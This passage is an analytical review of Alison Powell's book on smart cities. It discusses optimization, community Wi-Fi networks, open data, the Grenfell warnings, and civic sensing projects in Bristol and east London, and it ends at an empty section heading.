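# Alison Powell's "Undoing Optimization: Civic Action in Smart Cities"

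## The book's argument: how optimization narrows citizenship

*Undoing Optimization: Civic Action in Smart Cities* (Yale University Press, 2021) is a book by Alison Powell about citizenship in cities that run on networks, data and sensors. Powell teaches media and communications at the London School of Economics (LSE). In these cities, usually called smart cities, the government or its suppliers use such technologies to deliver services, for example by tracking buses or running a website where residents report broken street lights. Powell argues that running a city this way narrows what it means to be a citizen. Officials and companies come to treat residents mainly as users of services and suppliers of data, and civic groups that adopt the same technologies for their own ends often accept that role too.

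The 225-page book has five chapters between an introduction and a conclusion. The first covers network access, the second covers data and visions of optimization, and the third covers open data and audit. The last two cover civic voice and "the ends of optimization". In the conclusion, Powell proposes a right to "minimum viable datafication", meaning that designers should build services to gather less data and give great weight to viability over time and across contexts.

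The book draws its evidence from case studies, including volunteer-built wireless networks, a Bristol pilot that put damp sensors in people's homes, and a city farm in east London. According to LSE's profile, Powell received a doctorate in communication studies from Concordia University in 2008 and has many years of field experience with "technical cultures". Powell is described in a note to a talk for the University of Siegen, given under the book's title, as having worked on open-source projects, open hardware and community innovation for fifteen years.

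Datafication means turning activities and places into digital data that someone can store, compare and act on. Optimization, in mathematics, means choosing the feasible option that scores best on a stated objective, such as the shortest journey or the lowest cost per repair. Powell uses the word both for that kind of adjustment and for the belief that officials ought to run a city this way, so an objection to one may not apply to the other.

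The belief belongs to what Powell calls a techno-systemic frame. This shared way of picturing the city as a technical system shapes what governments, companies and activists ask for. One example, which Powell gives in a later chapter for Söderström and Datta's *Data Power in Action* (2024), is the assumption that citywide data will straightforwardly improve traffic management. Anyone who shares that assumption already thinks of measurement as the best way to know a city. Powell adds that grassroots groups share it too, and shift their efforts towards data because data makes them look legitimate. In a hypothetical case, parents who want a crossing outside a school learn to bring a traffic count. The book therefore does not sort projects into bad ones from above and good ones from below, since city hall and its critics may share the same idea of a good argument even if they disagree about everything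 else.

### Three smart cities and the citizens they assume

In a summary of the book for an LSE blog, Powell describes the smart city as three layers of technology, added one after another in both policy discussions and actual cities. Each layer came with an idea of what the city's residents would be like.

The connected city came first. In the late 1990s policymakers took up the language of networks, partly from sociologists such as Manuel Castells, whose "space of flows" described a world organized more by movement and exchange than by place. Policy focused on connectivity, and its ideal resident was the "networked citizen", who goes online to deal with the city and is also a customer for internet access. Fairbairn's *Technology and civic engagement* summarizes a launch event for the book at which Powell and a fellow author criticized the habit of equating network access with good citizenship.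 On that view, people without a connection have a deficit to make up before they can take part properly. Volunteers who built their own wireless networks instead treated access as a political project.

In the data city, which Powell dates to roughly the 2010s, governments and transport operators collected records from vehicles and commuters and combined them in search of "insights". Less is expected of the ideal resident here. Powell says that merely continuing to use a transport app can make someone a "good data citizen", while a second type audits government data to hold officials to account. The last model is the sensing city, envisioned as a place of integrated systems and constant feedback, where an attentive "sensing citizen" logs data about the surroundings.

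Each layer depends on the one before. Data systems physically needed connected infrastructure, since a bus with no network link cannot send its position to anyone. The sensing city depends on the data city for its purpose. A damp sensor in a flat is worth a council's money only if the council already believes that a stream of readings is a good basis for deciding what to do about damp. Powell remarks only briefly that sensing technology depends on an interpretation of data as a means of optimizing, but the point deserves more weight. Nobody had to argue for sensors from scratch, because this view of data was already established in the data city.

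The three layers work better as a history of what governments and vendors told residents a good citizen would do than as a history of equipment, which did not arrive in so neat a sequence. By the early 1980s, well before anyone promised connectivity to the public, British traffic engineers had wired road detectors to computers that retimed the signals, and had put "optimisation" in the system's name.

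### How the narrowing works

The argument has four steps, and they are not equally secure.

The book's argument begins with a point that is hard to dispute, which is that connectivity makes it easy to collect data. Once people carry phones and tap cards at ticket gates, their daily routines produce records of their movements without anyone having to hold a survey or a meeting. Powell notes that the spread of sensors across a city lowers the cost of surveillance in the same way.

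Whoever turns the records into something officials can use gains power. Around 2010 the publisher Tim O'Reilly popularized the phrase "government as a platform", meaning that the state supplies data and basic systems and others build services on top. Dashboards, the screens of charts and indicators that managers use to follow a service, are the version of this made for officials. In the chapter for Söderström and Datta, Powell describes how firms such as Siemens process urban data, build dashboards from it and can then sell the result back to cities as the main way to understand what is going on. The builder decides what counts as an instance of a thing and how to standardize and store it, and an official reading the dashboard cannot easily tell what the builder left out. Powell quotes a warning from Jamie Bartlett and Nathaniel Tkacz that a dashboard condenses messy data to make it easy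 to digest and can hide how trustworthy the data is.

Powell's fullest example of such an intermediary is Palantir, an American data company working for national rather than city government. In April 2020 the British government suspended its normal procurement rules to buy protective equipment quickly, and Palantir won a contract to manage pandemic data at what Powell calls an artificially low price. Powell interprets the price as an attempt to become part of the health service's infrastructure. Palantir lost a health and social care contract in 2021 after a public outcry that the campaign group Foxglove helped organize, but it bid again in 2022 for a much larger role. A supplier that has shaped the data is awkward to replace, and a city council has less bargaining power than a national health service.

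Intermediaries can be civic organizations as well as corporations. FixMyStreet, a British website made by the civic-technology organization mySociety, lets anyone mark a pothole or dumped rubbish on a map and sends the report to the responsible council. SeeClickFix is a similar service in the United States. mySociety's *Council-led changes to FixMyStreet* describes new features requested by Oxfordshire County Council, which uses the council edition as its main system for reporting faults. They include menus that filter reports by type of problem. mySociety built the features and gave them to every client council. They are a sensible improvement, but also a small example of how a council and its supplier now decide what form complaints take, including for residents of other counties. Residents whose concerns fit none of the menu's categories will have trouble reporting them.

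In the third step, Powell argues that officials' decisions drift towards whatever the available data covers and whichever outcomes are easiest to produce. A pothole report has a location, a date and a moment when someone closes it. A librarian can count loans and visits, but much of what a library does for a neighbourhood happens over decades and affects people who don't realise the library was the cause. In *Accountable machines*, a blog post that anticipates this part of the book, Powell (2016) allows that FixMyStreet lets a city respond to "an aggregate of individual reports", but asks whether any algorithmic process could value the long-term education and inclusion of a whole community. When money is short, a service with a chart of resolved cases has an advantage over one with testimony. This step depends on that shortage, or some other pressure to choose, because a rich council could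 fix the potholes and keep the library.

Last, the role of the citizen changes. If residents are useful because they generate records, then a good citizen is someone who generates them. In its ideal form, Powell writes, citizenship becomes an action that "contributes data to processes that streamline effective delivery of services". This leaves out arguing about which services the city should have, or who should decide, because such arguments don't streamline anything. The 2016 post traces this view of citizenship to marketing, where firms first built profiles of individuals in order to sell to them. Governments under austerity borrowed both the tools and the model, including the idea that enough technology would let each person deal with the state directly. In the later chapter, however, technology introduces a new intermediary.

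The book contrasts two route planners that do the same task but give people different roles. CycleStreets plans bicycle journeys in Britain, and volunteers, many of them cycling campaigners, have helped to build it and to improve the open map it uses. A volunteer who knows that a route follows a frightening road can correct the map and argue with other volunteers about what makes a route good. Citymapper is a commercial app for getting around by public transport and other means. The Institute for Transportation and Development Policy (ITDP, 2017) names it and Google Maps as the two large users of open transit data, planning trips across many cities. Apart from leaving data traces, Citymapper's customers only choose among the routes it offers.

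Both services draw on open data, so openness alone does not explain why one produces participants and the other customers. The difference is who can change the service. Powell goes further and calls the design of transport apps "coercive", which seems too strong for a product that a commuter can delete. A fairer criticism is that a company can learn very little about consent from continued use, and nothing about what sort of transport the user would vote for. Most commuters, though, have no wish to edit a map. CycleStreets' volunteers are a self-selected group with time and some technical confidence, and a city that listened only to them would be narrow in its own way.

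### An illustration with potholes

In a hypothetical example that is not from Powell's book, two wards have 100 potholes each. Residents of the first ward report 60 of them, while residents of the second, who perhaps work longer hours or have given up on the council, report 15. The council can afford 50 repairs and divides them in proportion to reports. There are 75 reports, so the first ward gets 50 × 60/75 = 40 repairs and the second gets 50 × 15/75 = 10, even though both have the same number of potholes.

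If the council then pays for the 25 repairs left on the list, 20 in the first ward and 5 in the second, every report is closed and the dashboard shows a perfect score in both wards. The council has fully optimized its measure, but 40 potholes remain in the first ward and 85 in the second, and nothing on the dashboard would prompt anyone to look for them.

The example simplifies how real councils work. British highway authorities also send out inspectors on a schedule, partly because a council that can show reasonable inspection has a legal defence if someone sues over a broken axle. But the simplification makes the mechanism easier to see, and it also leaves the argument open to an obvious reply.

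### Bad measures, or a bad idea?

One reply is that the fault lies with the council's choice of measure rather than with optimization. If the council inspected a sample of streets and learned that the first ward reports 60 percent of its potholes and the second 15 percent, it could divide each ward's reports by its reporting rate, get the true figure of 100 in both, and send 25 repairs to each. The same procedure would then produce a fair outcome. Ben Green's *The Smart Enough City* (2019) makes a similar argument. Green criticizes "tech goggles", his term for the habit of seeing every civic problem as a technical one, but grants that digital technology could change urban life as much as the steam engine did. He blames the over-simplification of cities rather than data and algorithms as such.

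Powell's later work gives the reply some support. The chapter for Söderström and Datta discusses the urban modeller Michael Batty, whose team simulated how Londoners might travel after the pandemic lockdowns under different mixes of home working, office working and transit. The scenarios varied more than the modellers had expected. Analysts can therefore sometimes use large datasets to find differences within a city that a simpler theory had missed.

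Powell would probably say that the correction repairs the allocation but leaves the role of the second ward's residents unchanged. They get their 25 repairs because an analyst adjusted a coefficient on their behalf. They have no more say than before over whether potholes should come ahead of the library, or over who does the adjusting. The remedy for bad data was also more data, which was the original argument for the sensing city. Powell wants people to ask of any scheme "for whom is this not optimal", but they can use a reporting rate to answer that only for harms that someone has already decided to count.

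The library example supports the same point. Economists usually price a library by asking residents what they would pay to keep it, and a council could enter the answer in its spreadsheet next to the potholes. But that method interviews people one at a time, as customers, and adds up the results. Powell objected to this focus on individuals in a 2016 post, asking "what aspects of our citizenship are collective?" She objects to treating the sum of individual preferences as a full account of what citizens want collectively, and to letting that sum replace argument among them. She does not reject calculation itself, since the same post ends with some hope that algorithms could support decisions for broad collective benefit. Better measurement does not resolve her objection, so I think it holds against the reply.

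The answer is less complete on three other matters, one of which is rationing. If a city has 200 potholes and money for 50 repairs, somebody must apply some rule to choose among them, and a critique of optimization does not supply one. The rules used before apps existed were also biased, because they favoured residents who knew which councillor to telephone. To show that platforms narrowed citizenship, Powell needs to describe how broad it was before, and for whom.

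Another question is whether reporting problems through a platform displaces other civic activity. Reporting a pothole takes two minutes, which may not come out of time someone would have spent at a public meeting. FixMyStreet may also draw in people who had never contacted a council, and some of them may go on to do more. Case studies like Powell's can show how a civic role takes shape in a particular project, but not how often it crowds out others. A researcher could test this by following the same residents' civic activity before and after their council adopts such a platform, and comparing them with residents of a similar council that does not.

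Austerity also complicates the causal story, because councils that lose much of their funding close libraries whether or not they have a dashboard. Powell claims that auditing and oversight can create arguments for withdrawing support from whatever is hard to render in data, not that data causes the closures. Determining how much optimization contributes would require comparing councils that faced similar cuts but relied on data to different degrees.

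## Community Wi-Fi and open data: what civic projects gained and conceded

The activists in Powell's earliest cases wanted communication rights rather than a more efficient city. Communication rights rest on the claim that being informed, taking part and being heard are all part of citizenship. The French broadcaster Jean d'Arcy had proposed a "right to communicate" in 1969, and a UNESCO commission took up the idea in 1980 during a dispute over who controlled the world's news.

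By the late 1990s many people had come to think of civic participation as a matter of internet access. The town of Blacksburg, Virginia, set out to put its whole population online, and supporters expected connected residents to take more part in local decisions. In an excerpt from the book, Powell argues that the language of networks made this link between participation and access look natural, and made civic activity that needs no connection look less important. Community Wi-Fi groups claimed the right to access for themselves by building their own networks. Internet access can inform people and help them speak, but it doesn't oblige anyone to listen to them.

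### How a community network works

Wi-Fi routers broadcast on radio frequencies that anyone may use without a licence. A router still needs a link to the wider internet, called backhaul, which in a café is the ordinary broadband subscription. By the early 2000s, routers had become cheap, but internet access was still expensive or patchy. Some popular models ran on Linux, so hobbyists could replace the manufacturer's software with their own.

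The simplest design is a set of shared hotspots, for which volunteers in Montreal wrote a program called WiFiDog. When a customer opens a browser in a café, the router shows a local welcome page, checks the customer's login with a central server and then lets the traffic through. Each hotspot connects to the internet only through its own café's subscription.

In a mesh, each router passes on traffic for the others. Suppose flats A, B and C stand in a row and only A has broadband. C's router cannot reach A's but can reach B's, which relays the traffic, so one subscription serves three homes. If B unplugs the router, C also goes offline unless the network can reroute through a fourth neighbour within range of both A and C. A mesh therefore saves money on subscriptions but needs more cooperation. Relaying also uses radio capacity, so connections tend to slow with each extra relay.

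Some activists saw this design as a political model. The founders of Consume, a London project that Heise's *Missing link* describes as the model for Berlin's network, hoped a mesh would help create a less hierarchical city. Interviewed by O'Dwyer in *Women in P2P*, Powell objects that the technical description becomes a substitute for the trust and organization that people still have to build. Even without a central node, a network can easily depend on one volunteer who knows how it works.

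### Fredericton, Montreal and Berlin

Fredericton, the capital of New Brunswick, Canada, has about 55,000 people. Richard, who works for the city, and Philpot write in *GoFred* that the city founded its own non-profit telecoms company, e-Novations, in 2001 because the big carriers faced no local competition. The company applied for federal "smart community" money and didn't get it, but the council told staff to carry on. In 2003 the city used spare capacity on its fibre network to offer free public Wi-Fi, called the Fred-eZone. The Wi-Fi network had 110 access points when it won a national award, according to ITBusiness.ca's *Fredericton plans to expand city-wide Wi-Fi network*.

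Middleton (2008), in *ICT Infrastructure as Public Infrastructure*, compared five Canadian networks and put the cost of the Fred-eZone at about $450,000, including $250,000 of equipment donated by Cisco. The city treated the service as basic infrastructure, like sidewalks, and did not design it to encourage civic participation. Middleton thought the fibre underneath was the more valuable public asset because it made connections cheaper for businesses and institutions and pushed commercial providers to improve. By about 2014 the company had renamed its services goFred, and its paying business customers were supporting the free hotspots. Richard and Philpot also list as a benefit that an IBM-owned security firm was using live network data to develop products it hoped to sell elsewhere. This fits Powell's picture of service users as suppliers of data, even though the network was publicly owned.

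Volunteers in Montreal formed Île Sans Fil ("wireless island") and began installing hotspots in July 2003. Michael Lenczner, a leading member, told APC that the group did not want to leave technology to companies or the government alone. For *WiFi publics*, Powell (2011) followed the group as a participant and observer from August 2004 to May 2007, and turned down a seat on its board. At first members made every decision by consensus, often in a bar, and anyone could join after attending three meetings. This led to three-hour meetings and furious arguments on the mailing list.

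Hosts paid $50 a year plus their own broadband bill, and volunteers did the technical work, so the network cost very little. As funders and journalists took an interest, the group handed most decisions to a board. In 2006 it closed its public wiki because the half-finished work on it looked unprofessional. The new structure helped the group win grants, but one long-standing member told Powell that it had gone from "geek friendly to geek unfriendly".

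Île Sans Fil's president presented a partnership at city hall in March 2007, with plans for a hundred hotspots in parks. The partnership had still not materialized by 2010, although the group announced during a municipal election that all three candidates had stressed free wireless access. Powell later told O'Dwyer that the city did eventually form a partnership to use the group's equipment and software. In June 2015 the City of Montréal launched a free network under its own name, MTLWiFi. It later made an agreement with ZAP, which Île Sans Fil had named as a successful copy of its model. The City of Montréal's *MTLWiFi, Internet access free of charge* now advertises more than 275 locations.

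The city did not own Berlin's Freifunk ("free radio"), and no single organization controlled its equipment. Residents learned to link their apartment buildings by radio in the early 2000s, when, as Fairbairn notes, internet providers struggled to serve neighbourhoods that the Wall had separated. One reason was that the telephone company had laid fibre in parts of the east after reunification, but early DSL broadband needed copper. Participants owned their routers and agreed to carry one another's traffic for free. The short Pico Peering Agreement set out these terms and guaranteed no particular level of service. Freifunk groups have since spread across Germany, and their volunteers wrote mesh software that became part of Linux.

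### Builders, users and the people who fix things

By July 2009, Île Sans Fil had more than 110,000 registered users, and over a hundred people had volunteered since 2003. Powell describes the volunteers and users as two publics. Members of the "geek public" argued about the network and rebuilt it, gaining friends, skills and some standing in the city. The "community public" was the wider population they said they were building it for.

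When Powell asked volunteers whom community Wi-Fi was for, the answers ranged from "for everyone" to "for us, for people like us". The first hotspots went into places where the volunteers already spent time. Middleton reports the criticism that a group of young, white, mainly francophone men had built a network for themselves. (Powell was a research assistant on Middleton's project, so their accounts of Montreal are not fully independent.)

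In surveys from January and April 2006, users cared more about access being free of charge than about being able to contribute to the network. Volunteers had filled the welcome pages with local art and tools for meeting other people in the café, including a story that continued from hotspot to hotspot, with a different character at each. Most of the users Powell interviewed ignored the personal profiles and saw the local content as something to click past before reading their email. The list of people online was meant to bring strangers together, but one user checked it to judge how much bandwidth was left and avoided busy places.

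It would be unfair to call this a failure of citizenship, because using Wi-Fi to send an email doesn't commit anyone to joining a movement. Many of the people Powell interviewed would have preferred to connect anonymously, so the city's current network, which requires no password, suits them better in that respect than the volunteers' network did.

Berlin's difficulty was upkeep. Spreading control among many households also spreads the chores, and some households will not do them. Each rooftop router needs someone with access to the roof who will replace it after a storm and update its software for years. If that person moves away, neighbours further along the mesh may lose their connection. Once commercial broadband arrived, many participants no longer needed the mesh themselves, so maintaining it became more of a favour to others. German courts could also hold the owner of an open connection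 responsible for what strangers did on it, so Freifunk groups sent traffic through tunnels to shield members until legislators narrowed this liability in 2017.

The Detroit Digital Justice Coalition formed in 2009, and from 2012 its allies trained residents as "digital stewards", who studied their neighbourhood's needs and relationships before deciding what to install. The later Equitable Internet Initiative worked through established community groups in three neighbourhoods and aimed at first to connect fifty households in each. This approach is close to Powell's recommendation to O'Dwyer that technical activists show more humility and work with organizers who already know how to build trust and involve many people. But it is slow, and the initial target of 150 homes was small for a city of more than 600,000 people. Trained stewards also still need money for equipment and backhaul.

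### Did the networks deliver anything?

Powell's charge that civic projects reproduce the terms they oppose is partly right about Montreal. The volunteers wanted a community medium but mostly produced a free service with customers. Their own role as citizens grew, though, as they debated how a piece of infrastructure should work, changed it, and negotiated with city hall. The role was narrower for people who only used the service, a difference that a count of registered users would not show.

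The Montreal volunteers' service was also good value. It reached people indoors, where they wanted to sit with a laptop, at almost no public cost. By comparison, Toronto Hydro Telecom, a company the city owned indirectly, spent about $2 million on One Zone, a network that covered six square kilometres of downtown, mainly outdoors, and cost users $29 a month. Middleton found the network robust but not very usable, and the company had sold it by 2008.

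Middleton's more serious objection is that both cities, like Fredericton, mostly offered a second connection to people who already had one. Users needed a laptop or smartphone, and nobody guaranteed that the service would stay available. The Lac Seul First Nation in northern Ontario, by contrast, owned its wireless network and had no earlier service to fall back on. The network's builders, like those in Detroit, began with people who lacked a connection. It cost about $600,000 to set up, including computers and staff, and was built to carry medical consultations and video meetings as well as ordinary internet access. It was less reliable than its users would have liked, partly because of the weather, but Middleton judged that it brought the most benefits of the five.

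Montreal would probably have gained some of the benefit anyway, since cafés in cities without a group like Île Sans Fil also came to offer free Wi-Fi. The group seems to have brought it sooner and raised expectations. Lenczner summed up its success as "domesticating free Wi-Fi in Montreal", which is a real achievement but a much smaller one than remaking the city.

### Open data and the citizen as auditor

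Wireless activists could start by buying a router, but open-data activists depended on governments to publish the data they held. Open data is data, usually from government, that anyone may use and share, and campaigners expected it to shift power towards the public. Powell (2014), in *'Datafication', transparency, and good governance of the data city*, pointed out that data about daily life can be valuable to corporations and governments as well as to the people who produce it. For example, a published bus timetable helps both residents and mapping companies, though the companies are likely to benefit more.

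Britain is an unusually clear example of the role that open data can imply for citizens. In 2010 the new government asked English councils to publish all spending items over £500, and ministers hoped that "armchair auditors" would look for waste. That year the government also announced that it would abolish the Audit Commission, the public body that oversaw the professional auditing of councils. Citizens could now inspect council spending themselves, at a time when the state planned to inspect less and councils faced deep cuts.

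Powell thinks such audits can put citizens in a "reactionary position", responding to what officials have already recorded, and their findings can then become an argument for cuts. Take a hypothetical council with two libraries. The larger costs £300,000 a year and lends 60,000 books, or £5 a loan. The smaller costs £150,000 and lends 15,000, or £10 a loan. A volunteer who compares the two will correctly conclude that the smaller branch is twice as expensive per loan. But if local teenagers also do their homework there and older people get help with forms, the £150,000 includes the cost of those services, while the number of loans doesn't reflect their value. The council can still cite the comparison as evidence of waste found by a member of the public.

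A campaigner could also use the same spreadsheet to argue against cuts, by showing that they have fallen on the poorest wards or that a consultant's fee would have kept the smaller library open. Powell's argument is strongest where the published figures cover costs much better than benefits, as they do in much of local government. Few residents took up the armchair role, so its direct effect on cuts was probably smaller than either ministers or critics expected.

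Some civic groups tried to change what the data contained. Bath: Hacked, a volunteer group in the west of England, worked with the local council from about 2013 to run hack days and a public data store. Developers could use live counts of free spaces in the city's car parks, for example. This was useful to drivers and a fairly pure case of optimization, using data that machines already collected. Volunteers also mapped which shops and cafés a wheelchair user could enter, a project for which the group decided what was worth recording and gathered the data itself. Bath: Hacked changed what residents could find out about their city, although it is harder to identify a budget or policy that it changed.

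Open Referral, which the organizer Greg Bloom started in the United States in 2014, worked on directories of food banks, shelters, clinics and similar services. Helplines and charities each kept their own list, and these were often incompatible and out of date. The project developed a shared format for describing an organization, its services, where they are and who is eligible, so that many directories could use one corrected entry. Helpline organizations in the United States adopted the format, and the British government later recommended a version of it to councils.

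This kind of work is standards activism, an attempt to influence the categories and formats that other people's data must follow. If a format has no place to record that a food bank asks for no identity papers, someone without papers cannot search for one that will help. An activist who gets that field added changes what every directory using the standard can show, which is more than most auditors of a finished dataset can do. The concession is that the activist has to argue in the language of data systems, and few of the people who need a food bank will be in the meeting. A better directory also does not create more shelter beds, and someone must keep its entries current, the same unglamorous upkeep that wore on Berlin's volunteers.

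### Warnings before the Grenfell Tower fire

Powell's case of residents whose documented warnings went unheeded before a fatal fire matches Grenfell Tower, a block of social housing in west London where a fire killed 72 people on 14 June 2017. *After Grenfell* (Rampen, 2017) reports that within hours of the fire the Grenfell Action Group, a residents' campaign, reminded its blog readers that it had posted "numerous warnings" about fire safety. Inside Housing (2026) describes ignored complaints, serious maintenance problems and a miserable refurbishment in the years before. The public record confirms that residents gave warnings and that these were dismissed. However, "data" is a loose term for their evidence, because most of it consisted of blog posts, letters and complaints rather than measurements.

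The residents had gathered evidence about a public service, published it and sent it to the people responsible, which is much of what advocates of open government ask of citizens. Mark Cridge, chief executive of mySociety, whose websites carry complaints to councils, called the fire an example of "what happens when citizens fail to have influence over those with power" (mySociety, 2017). The public inquiry's final report in 2024 found that the tower's managers had come to regard some residents as militant troublemakers. Further complaints, however well documented, could then have confirmed that view.

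Grenfell is weak evidence against optimization in particular, because landlords ignored tenants long before dashboards existed. It is much better evidence that people can be informed and speak up without being heard. The tenants needed someone with a duty to answer them and a regulator able to punish a landlord who didn't. Parliament strengthened the regulation of social housing in 2023, partly in response to the fire. Ed Daffarn, a leading campaigner who lived in the tower for 16 years, told Inside Housing in 2026 that "nothing, or so little, has changed for social housing tenants".

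## Home sensors, data commons and the value of friction

The Grenfell tenants mostly had letters and blog posts, which their landlord found easy to dismiss. Civic sensing gives residents instruments to measure conditions such as damp or air quality themselves, in the hope that a landlord or regulator will find a month of readings harder to dismiss than a complaint. But most of the devices are cheap, so an unwilling official can reply that the readings aren't accurate.

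*Just good enough data* (Gabrys, Pritchard and Barratt, 2016) draws on work monitoring air with residents of northeastern Pennsylvania who feared pollution from fracking. "Just good enough data" comes from low-cost instruments and people's own observations, and residents can use it to build a different account of an environmental problem. Whether data is good enough depends on what someone wants to do with it. Suppose a cheap monitor reads 30 percent too high. Its readings could not prove that a gas company broke a legal limit. But if they jump on the same nights that neighbours hear a compressor venting, residents have a good reason to ask the regulator to bring a better instrument, though this only helps if the regulator comes.

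Residents can also pool their readings in a data commons, which is held and governed jointly by the people who contribute to it or depend on it. The economist Elinor Ostrom studied shared fisheries and irrigation systems that local people had kept going for generations by agreeing who could take how much and penalizing anyone who took more. Copying a humidity reading doesn't use it up, so the main dangers to a data commons are misuse and neglect rather than overuse. A map of damp flats could help tenants put pressure on a landlord, but it could also help an insurer decide which streets to avoid. Members therefore need rules, which open data lacks, about who may use the data and for what.

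### Damp homes in Bristol

Powell's main example of civic sensing is a pilot called Dampbusters. Knowle West Media Centre, an arts and technology organization in Bristol, ran it to test the "Bristol Approach", a method for letting residents choose a problem and build a commons around it. Powell places the pilot in Knowle West, but the homes were in Easton and Lawrence Hill, in another part of the city. The fullest account is Balestrini's doctoral thesis, *A City in Common* (2017), though Balestrini helped design the method and so was not a neutral judge of it.

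From November 2015, the centre's staff spent about four months finding out what bothered people. They called and visited neighbourhood groups, while two artists talked to residents in nail bars, tattoo parlours and cafés. Staff then picked out issues that enough people cared about to come to workshops, that sensors and open data could help with, and on which a prototype could make a difference by the end of the pilot. This left damp homes, the use of high streets, and the link between urban wildlife and health. About 60 people aged 13 to 80 came to a workshop, where each table had a bell to ring when someone used jargon. Damp soon attracted the most interest.

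Residents chose damp, but from a list that staff had already limited to problems a sensor might help with. The centre's director told Balestrini that staff had checked whether issues had "the potential to be sensed". High rent would probably not have made the list, because residents don't need a sensor to detect it. Powell criticizes city governments for drifting towards problems that suit the available data, and the same thing happened in this project, which was meant as an alternative.

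The group built five "Frogboxes", frog-shaped cases that each held a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer) and a sensor for temperature and humidity. Five households with severe damp kept them for two weeks in the summer of 2016. Each box took a reading every five minutes, or about 4,000 in total. One stopped early, possibly because children got it wet. The boxes sat on cardboard lily pads, on which tenants noted when they showered, cooked or dried clothes.

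Temperature and humidity together show when condensation is likely. In a room at 20°C with 65 percent relative humidity, water will condense on any surface colder than about 13°C, which in a badly insulated flat may include the wall behind the wardrobe. If the air is much drier and the wall is still wet, the water is more likely to be coming through the roof or up from the ground. This matters because landlords often blame condensation on how tenants live, whereas fixing a leaking roof is plainly the landlord's job.

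But humid air is not necessarily the tenant's fault. The tenant may be unable to afford heating, or the landlord may never have fitted an extractor fan. The lily pads covered only what tenants did, so tenants learned about their own habits, such as opening the bathroom window straight after a shower. This was useful, but they might have learned something different from a diary of the landlord's repairs.

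At a hack day, volunteers combined the Frogbox readings with ten years of damp reports from Bristol City Council, residents' own reports, council data on health and communities, and Land Registry house prices. They found that damp was related to terrain and the number of people in a home, but not necessarily to income. Readings from five homes could hardly support these findings, so they must rest mainly on the reports. Like pothole reports, these depend partly on who bothers to complain.

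Those ten years of reports also mean the council already knew about the damp. Crooks and Currie (2021), in *Numbers will not save us*, warn that data activism can make communities responsible for documenting harms the state already knows about, and can make it harder to hear what people would have said in their own words. Bristol's tenants had told the organizers that councils and landlords often ignored damp, and it is not obvious why an official who had ignored ten years of reports would act on two weeks of sensor readings.

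### Who disagreed, and why the council struggled

Some of the quarrels were about equipment. A group who preferred Arduino, a rival to the Raspberry Pi among hobbyists, left a workshop when the others chose the Pi. Powell reports that residents also disagreed about how to interpret the data, and some wanted to build businesses around the sensors.

That last wish caused the most interesting dispute. A housing association asked to buy Frogboxes, and the volunteer who had led the technical work decided to start a company to supply and service them. Other people had designed the case and tested the boxes at home, and the group had not agreed in advance who owned the result. The group agreed to support the company as long as the technology stayed open source, and negotiated conditions for adding the resulting data to the commons.

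They were less clear about what kind of commons it was. Participants were more comfortable with a community non-profit holding the data than with the council doing so. They also decided that the data had to be open, except for private details such as the location of damp reports, which they would publish only as anonymous totals. Yet the model resident in the media centre's booklet, *The Bristol Approach in action*, licenses home readings "for non-profits only", which means the data is not open. Most tenants seem to have cared more about getting rid of the damp than about any of this.

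Powell writes that the council struggled to use the data to deal with damp in council homes because it no longer employed a damp inspector. An officer can use humidity readings to decide which flat to visit first, but somebody still has to go there, find the cause, such as a broken gutter, and get it repaired. A local energy charity trained 16 residents to recognize different kinds of damp, so volunteers took on part of an inspector's work, but they had no power over landlords. The organizers also gave council officers their evidence and suggested changes to the licensing of private landlords. However, a new mayor took office during the pilot, and the organizers were unsure whether the council's support would last. Knowle West Media Centre (2018) lists training, new skills and future partnerships among the results, but it does not list any home repairs.

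One tenant did get a definite result, a refund from his energy company. He was unemployed and couldn't afford to heat his very damp house. Along with his Frogbox, he tried an ordinary electricity meter, which showed that he was using less than the company had billed him for. The evidence worked because it contradicted a specific bill from a company that could correct it.

Damp sensors have since done better in London, where councils run them. The London Office for Technology and Innovation, which helped organize the pilot, reports that councils found homes at risk earlier and could act before the damp became severe (LOTI, 2025). *Internet of Things (IoT) Sensors for Damp and Mould (Follow-up)* (Bibby and Blair, 2025) evaluated the scheme across 17 boroughs after the winter of 2024–25 and found that the season made less difference than expected, although alerts did rise. In these boroughs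 the readings go to people whose job is to respond. Since October 2025 English law has also required social landlords to investigate a significant damp hazard within ten working days. Powell's objection to the tenant's role still applies, since tenants mainly have to put up with a sensor on the wall, but many would happily do that in return for a dry bedroom.

### Connected Seeds and hybrid knowledge

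Powell's more hopeful example is a project at Spitalfields City Farm in east London. *The Right to the Sustainable Smart City* (Heitlinger, Bryan-Kinns and Comber, 2019) describes how researchers from Queen Mary University of London worked with the farm from October 2015 to March 2017. They recruited 15 "seed guardians", with origins in countries including Bangladesh, Zimbabwe, Turkey and Trinidad, who each grew one or two crops and donated seed to a shared library.

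The researchers put sensors in eight of the gardens to measure light, air pressure, and the temperature and moisture of the air and soil. Each unit took hourly readings and sent them over the mobile network once a day to save its battery. Thieves took some units, and the network was unreliable. The team collected two months of data and could not show it to growers until the end of the season. Powell says the data was full of gaps and sometimes wrong, although a reader could guess from it when the weather had been warm or when something had broken.

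The growers' knowledge was much more useful. A visitor to the library puts a jar of seeds on a pad to start a slideshow, and turns a wheel to hear one-minute recordings of the person who grew them. One guardian, Lutfun, explains how to grow kodu, which produces gourds. In Bangladesh a moth pollinates the flowers at night, but in London the grower has to do it by hand in the evening, when the male flower is open. A gardener who didn't know this would get no gourds, even with perfect readings for soil, air and light.

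What Powell calls hybrid knowledge comes from considering sensor readings alongside growers' stories and the behaviour of the plants, and treating all three as evidence. The word "hybrid" also suits the farm, where people and plants from elsewhere have adapted to London and to each other. In a talk for Tilburg University's *TILT seminar*, Powell described sensor systems that fail but succeed in "revealing living knowledge".

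This overstates the role of the failure. The team had always planned to interview guardians at the start and end of the season, and Lutfun's advice would have been just as good if every sensor had worked. Not all the growers concluded that they needed less data, either. One of them, Nat, imagined a citywide network of pollen sensors that would show gardeners which months were short of food for bees, so they could plant flowers to fill the gap. The project is good evidence that sensors miss a lot of what growers know, but it doesn't show that using sensors conflicts with that knowledge.

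The seed library also works as a commons, which the Frogbox data never quite did. Members take seed home, and Spitalfields City Farm's *Connected seeds library* page encourages them to return some at the end of the season so that stocks don't run out. Everyone can see what is shared, what they should give back and what will happen if nobody does.

### What friction is supposed to do

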